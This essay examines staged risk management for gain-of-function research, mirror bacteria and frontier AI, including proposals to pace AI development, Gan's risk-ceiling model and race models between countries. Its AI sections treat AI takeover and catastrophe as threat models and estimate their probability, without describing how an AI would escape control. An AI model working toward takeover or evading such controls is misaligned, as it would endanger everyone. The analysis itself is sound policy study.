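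The experts also disagreed about whether the research was useful, so the assessment did not resolve the dispute. The government set new conditions for review in January 2017, and in December the NIH said it would again consider funding the research. In 2018, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories both received approval to continue. The influenza pause ended with the two sides about as far apart as before, whereas the pause on gene splicing had ended with rules that most scientists accepted and was followed by tests of the hazard.

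Rozell concludes that people should use risk assessments to find safer ways to do the research, rather than expect them to settle whether it goes ahead. This advice could have applied to a 2018 case in which Canadian scientists made an extinct horsepox virus and argued that the work might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. But a safe vaccine already existed, and critics feared that the paper would help others recreate smallpox. If somebody had asked at the start whether a safer vaccine required this experiment, the answer would probably have been no.

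### From review to prohibition

American policy has since become much stricter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told scientists how the agency would end or suspend existing projects. A permanent policy followed in July 2026.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers work on any biological agent that could do serious harm to society, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. The government will not fund such work if it aims at any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and reviving an extinct one.

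A single independent body will review borderline projects, so the funding agency will no longer review them alone. The policy also requires scientists to halt a project immediately if it starts to look like prohibited research, and to tell the funding agency within 24 hours. They can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report such a project. The ban does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must report it.

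The policy drew mixed reactions. According to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks it could turn out too permissive or too restrictive. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) calls the line between prohibited and borderline research ambiguous. By contrast, Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the review of borderline cases because no list can cover everything research might produce.

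The projects already on hold suggest the critics have a point. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Science's news report, says 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will last until the review body and the agencies' detailed rules are in place. These were due in October and November 2026.

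The policy could also be too lenient, because its definition of potential danger leaves out experiments where experts consider a harmful outcome possible but highly unlikely. Without some such limit, reviewers would have to examine nearly every experiment. But a 1-in-10,000 chance of creating and releasing a virus that kills 80 million people still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

### Mirror life

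A footnote to the same policy adds the creation of mirror organisms to the prohibited research. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. No such organism exists, but chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

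People once expected mirror life to be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that Ed Regis and George Church proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not affect other life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers $3 million to work towards mirror cells and, in the grant's words, "safely deploy" them.

Some of those researchers later changed their minds, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. In December 2024 they were among the 38 scientists who warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) that the same incompatibility could make mirror bacteria catastrophic. The 38 scientists had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

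Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could use fewer nutrients than an ordinary bacterium, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *Microbial Primer* argues that a host's body would contain enough of them. A mirror bacterium could then be extremely dangerous just by growing unchecked, without producing any toxin. Animals and plants could be vulnerable too.

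The 38 scientists did not trust containment to prevent this. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), they thought laboratory barriers could fail, as could attempts to engineer bacteria that cannot live outside the lab. *Microbial Primer* concludes that countermeasures after an escape would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Even very good laboratories might not be enough to contain mirror bacteria. Suppose 20 laboratories keep them for 50 years, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an escape in any year. The chance of at least one escape is then 63 per cent. Taleb and colleagues' arithmetic of ruin fits this case well, because the risk recurs every year. A single escape of a hardy mirror bacterium could be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas escaped K-12 would almost certainly have died.

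Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the group recommended against research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. There is still time to decide, because the group thought in 2024 that the technology was at least ten years away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years.

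### Doubts about the danger

Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so the case against creating one rests on inference from ordinary biology. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* says the immune system is "not completely defenseless". The capsule around anthrax bacteria contains a mirror amino acid, and a vaccine based on it produced antibodies. But the body probably could not mount its full response to mirror proteins, and the article does not recommend relying on a partial one. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British scientific advisers said that mirror structure might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

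Others stress the benefits. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* says that most discussion has focused on the dangers. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan where one speaker predicted new drugs and materials and argued that making mirror life would greatly speed up their development. Huxiu reports that some scientists consider a ban premature.

These are reasons to think a catastrophe less likely than the 2024 group feared, but they do little to show that containment would work. Much of the promised benefit comes from individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and which the critics of mirror life do not want to ban. Refusing to make the organism therefore seems to give up fairly little, unless work on the molecules would be far slower without the organism.

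Researchers, funders and policymakers responded to the warning with a joint statement, carried by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Huxiu reports that no government had yet passed a law against it, so the American funding ban does not bind private companies or other countries. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a plan from the research organisation RAND, which expects little from rules that adapt as problems appear, because there may be few reliable early warnings and it may be too late to prevent the harm once the first organism exists. RAND therefore recommends that the United States start by working with other scientific powers, especially China.

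### Where to draw the line

Staged trials suited recombinant DNA because researchers could study the danger in parts. Volunteers could swallow E. coli K-12 without the feared genes, and researchers could give those genes to mice under containment. An accident at an early stage would most likely have harmed a few people at worst. Strict rules at the start therefore slowed research somewhat but let scientists safely find out whether they could relax the rules.

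Proceeding in stages also works for most influenza research, which adds little to the danger from natural strains. It works badly when the purpose of an experiment is to create a virus that could cause a pandemic, because even a single vial carries the full danger. A successful experiment adds to that danger even if it provides useful knowledge. Containment can reduce the risk, but it is better to look first for a safer experiment that answers the same question. If there is none, someone has to decide before the work begins whether the answer is worth the risk.

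If the 2024 group is even roughly right, research on mirror bacteria should stop before the first trial. No smaller-scale test could show how a living cell spreads without using something that can itself spread. A deliberately weakened mirror bacterium might come close, but its makers would have to know beforehand that it was weak enough, and making it would be a step towards making a hardier one.

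Scientists can learn something about the risks of mirror organisms without making one, though not enough to prove them harmless. For example, they can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, much as they tested K-12 separately from the genes they feared. Bad results would strengthen the case for a ban. Lifting it would require very broad evidence of safety, because a mirror bacterium that could not infect people might still destroy crops.

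It is harder to decide exactly where to draw the line. A ban on only the finished mirror organism might come too late, because each advance in making its parts leaves less work for anyone willing to ignore the ban. Banning all mirror molecules would mean giving up useful medicines, even though the molecules alone do not pose the danger. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* proposes restricting work aimed at mirror organisms and screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, while allowing useful mirror molecules.

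## Whether stages hold when developers compete: the case of AI

A trial lowers risk only if a bad result stops the next trial. AI companies have a strong reason to ignore warnings, because a company that stops may lose its customers and its lead to one that continues. Governments face similar pressure.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

Several leading AI developers have published safety frameworks built around *if-then commitments*. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. For example, a company might adopt the stopping rule that if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until the safeguards are hard to get around and the model is hard to steal.

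The rule works only if the tests reveal the capability and the company judges its safeguards correctly, and nobody yet knows how to ensure either reliably. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should not wait for the necessary research, which could easily take decades, and that they should instead publish rough commitments early and revise them as problems appear, much as they already do with their products. Karnofsky accepts that such commitments will often be vague and poorly justified. Critics might therefore do better to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists the main open questions and eventually resolves them.

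Revising the rules is a form of trial and error, so it works best while a bad rule can do only limited damage. A company that may revise its own rules also has a strong incentive to decide that a threshold was too low if a model crosses it shortly before launch. Sometimes the company will be right. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its gene-splicing rules four times in five years, but it had the results of hazard tests to justify the changes.

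By late 2026 some of these promises had a basis in law, though mainly as duties to disclose. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, as a federal version of state laws in California and New York. The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report on their models and the risks of using them internally, and report incidents. It would also give the government an emergency power to shut systems down. But on a first reading, thezvi found no requirement to keep the risk of catastrophe below any particular level, so a company could apparently meet its reporting duties while running a very large risk.

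Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own framework and another it wrote to comply with the California law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". That may be unfair, since a company can reasonably aim higher than the law requires. But the law presumably cannot hold it to those higher aims.

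### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter stating that neither companies nor countries want to slow down alone, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

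Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises its three stages. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate, and eventually there would be some coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

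Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. He still considered a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

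Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer, and to let an agency extend it. The wait is meant to prevent a process in which each model builds the next without any human understanding what is happening. It resembles a graduated trial, because people can watch how a model behaves in other work before they let it help design its successor. However, they will miss any problem that takes longer than the wait to appear.

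The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already published a wider set of proposals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four options:

- *Pause.* Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- *Set minimum shares.* Companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. They have to publish the code and results of the safety research, so they gain little by passing off other work as safety.
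- *Use older models for research.* Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- *Cap the risk.* Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a limit such as a 1 per cent existential risk per month.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk cap would be best if people could run it well, but admit that the assessments would be subjective. The cap of 1 per cent a month is also very loose by the standards in earlier sections. A company that used its full allowance would impose an 11 per cent risk each year, and three such companies together would impose about 31 per cent. Kent's limit for a collider was one in 10¹⁵ a year. Such a loose cap makes sense only if the alternative is even more dangerous.

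*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a scheme that is easier to check. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would verify the figures, and a cap would shift most of that computing power away from making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid AI-driven progress by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up more lasting rules.

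### A delay that outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when the safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and the company decides what counts as safety research.

Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. The November announcement was therefore less of a new sacrifice, but the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and probably gave up much of its lead. If so, competition does not always prevent a company from waiting.

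Evaluators inside the companies could check some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them, but thezvi reports that the evaluators have not received the full access employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

The delay may also be too short to matter much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 14-day wait postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate. If the company kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and three and a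 half to five months, respectively. All these estimates are very uncertain.

They measure only how much later the dangerous systems arrive. Anthropic said it was delaying to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of good work on those might improve safety much more than having the dangerous systems arrive three days later, but nobody knows how much it would.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

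*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling and that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline is there because a rival would overtake a company that waited longer. The regulator has to make both promises before learning how productive safety research is.

The model begins when an AI system can fully automate software engineering. It ends when one can beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer's computing power doubles every six months, and it divides this among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. At any moment, the hazard rate is

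(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state risk of having the current model in use, *k* is the step risk for each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Every 0.69 added to *S* halves the danger. Slower progress prolongs the state risk and leaves the total step risk unchanged. So slowing down helps only if people use the time to learn, or if it reduces their exposure to the most dangerous models.

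Gan sets the ceiling at about 5 per cent a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved 5.8 times. If the developer used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central figure for productivity, and the work would take at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than about 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as the central figure, no plan could meet both the risk ceiling and the time limit. At half the central figure, for example, the work would take more than 34 months.

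That calculation leaves no computing power for building anything. Gan therefore considers a plan called *learn-then-replay*. For 12 months the developer does only safety research, and then it follows its original path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so research that would have used half of it needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The developer can keep both promises with this plan if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the central figure. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan cannot say whether any plan would work.

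At 69 per cent, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent for full speed in Gan's main scenario. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the central figure, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and the loss would fall to about 4 per cent. The risk would again be about 8 per cent if productivity was exactly at the central figure.

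A ceiling alone guarantees much less than these results suggest. A developer whose danger stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would keep both promises and still have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is much lower under learn-then-replay because the danger stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total risk would avoid this problem but would be just as hard to meet by a deadline.

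### Where the 75 and the 8 come from

Gan took the 75 per cent, the 18 months and the permitted delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 75 per cent is a judgement, and others disagree with it. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

The central figure for the productivity of safety research is also a judgement, and the 8 per cent depends on it. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of independent risk assessments would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the pause to have this effect, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Because the model assumes that a pause would make AI much safer, it cannot show that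 this is true, but it can show what else must be true if the assumption is right.

The 57 and 69 per cent thresholds do not depend on the danger at full speed being 75 per cent. If that danger is lower, Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the same productivity is needed. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving computing power from customers to safety without delaying any capability cuts a risk of 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or a risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent.

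Learn-then-replay also depends on early lessons still applying to the last and strongest model. People who worry about a first critical try doubt that they will. If half the knowledge lost its value by then, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan's central figure.

If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring older models for research would raise it by 16.8, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models and learn nothing from it. (Gan sets both rules to use up the full year of delay, so the second one requires models from 21 months earlier instead of nine.) A year's pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the developer would return with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous levels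 faster. But this assumes that hurrying does not make each step riskier, and many people fear that a sudden restart would do that.

In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the beginning. Bostrom's case for pausing once the system exists rests on faster safety progress later, but Gan finds that this alone does not make a later pause better. If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time for a 12-month pause is after about nine months. Even then, delaying the pause lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent. A pause can also come too late, because at full speed three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months and the danger passes the ceiling in the fourteenth month.

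### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

Gan assumes that the developer obeys the regulator and that the rival is only a date on a calendar. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the second country gets a share *s*. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected results are:

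- First: (1 − *s*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Second: *sπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both countries face the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*s*)*π*), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. Each country then prefers going first to letting the other go first if the prize is worth more than 2, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 102. With a prize of 10, the first country expects to lose 46 and the second expects to lose 50. Both would do far better if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost 1,000, the range would extend from 2 to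 1,002.

Tan's conclusion that smaller disasters will not slow the race is too strong even in Tan's own model. A disaster that lowered *π* from 50 to 10 per cent would raise the bottom of the range from 2 to 10, because the winner would be less likely to collect the prize. But a disaster that only showed how bad a catastrophe could be would have no effect.

The harm from a catastrophe matters again if a country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, but greater harm then makes the race worse. Suppose a country gives its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 per cent. Going first is then worth an extra 10 to it, a tenth of the 100 it would lose in a catastrophe, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds similar reasoning in statements by the heads of several AI companies, though the companies cannot all be the safest.

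Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to go first, but in the example the second country would need about 49.5 per cent of it to eliminate the suicide region. Another remedy is to make the first country pay for a disaster, since a penalty that only one side pays does not cancel out. Nobody could collect the penalty after extinction, but Tan replies that it could still deter reckless deployment because nobody knows beforehand whether a failure would be survivable.

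### When pausing is in a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result. They consider two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. They assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A country that pauses is less likely to win, but still can.

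The cost of catastrophe again decides little when it is low, but a high enough cost makes pausing the better choice. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these thresholds, where a safe win is worth 1:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about what it takes to win | Pause if the rival pauses, when catastrophe costs more than | Pause even if the rival races, when catastrophe costs more than |
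|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Higher | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Above 8.9 times, each should pause whatever the other does. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good would therefore pause in every row.

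A country in the lead has more reason to pause. Suppose it would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice, with the other assumptions as in the first row. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 3, the leader should pause and the other country should race. The leader would know that its rival was racing, but would still have a 62 per cent chance of winning safely.

### Why the two models disagree

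Tan compares only going first with going second, so somebody deploys a system in both cases, and it is equally likely to fail. If a country could stop all deployment, it would get 0 instead of −46 in the example with a prize of 10, and the size of the catastrophe would matter a great deal. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country can reduce the shared risk by pausing, because it may still win and would then deploy a safe system.

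If a country that paused were certain to lose to a rival that raced, their model would lead to Tan's conclusion that no catastrophe, however large, would make it worth pausing alone. But pausing together would still be better for both countries when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 2.3, assuming they are equally able and the winner takes the whole prize. Fear of catastrophe may therefore fail to make a country pause alone and still give it a good reason to accept an agreement.

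Roussel and colleagues probably overestimate what a pause achieves. A pause is unlikely to remove all the risk, and they acknowledge that a country that loses the race might go on to build its own dangerous system. Tan is probably too pessimistic about waiting. In the model, more research time makes AI safer, but neither side gets any extra time in the comparison between going first and going second.

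Some evidence suggests that holding back would also slow a rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and might not catch up. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If this one outlet's estimates are roughly right, the rival's speed depends partly on the leader's, and waiting achieves more than Tan assumes.

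It is harder to tell whether governments would agree to wait together. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. The American and Chinese responses to Amodei's first essay suggest otherwise. However, a government willing to pause alongside its rival might still publicly reject a pause if it did not trust the rival to comply.

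### "A rival will do it anyway"

If a rival really will go ahead, refusing to proceed does not remove the danger. A developer can then reasonably compare the risk of taking part with the risk of letting the rival proceed. Suppose the rival is about to deploy a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. A developer that could prevent that deployment by first deploying its own system, with a 10 per cent chance, would halve the risk.

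But going first helps only if it prevents the rival's deployment or makes it safer. If both systems go into use and their risks are independent, the total risk is 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent from the rival's system alone. If both systems share one fixed danger, the developer adds less to the total but may bring the catastrophe forward. A developer that cites its rival to justify deployment therefore needs to explain how its own system would reduce the danger, because being slightly more careful than the rival is not enough.

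The argument also cannot justify leaving a lead unused. If the rival is six months behind, the developer has up to six months for tests and safety research before the rival can do the same thing. Anthropic's six-week delay would use about a quarter of that. A developer with no lead is much less able to wait alone, which is a reason for a law that applies to all its domestic competitors.

The argument also does not justify opposing an agreement. Each side may be racing only because it expects the other to race, in which case both would gain from a pause they could verify. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. Developers who say they would stop if their rivals did should support audits and limits that apply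 to everyone, including themselves.
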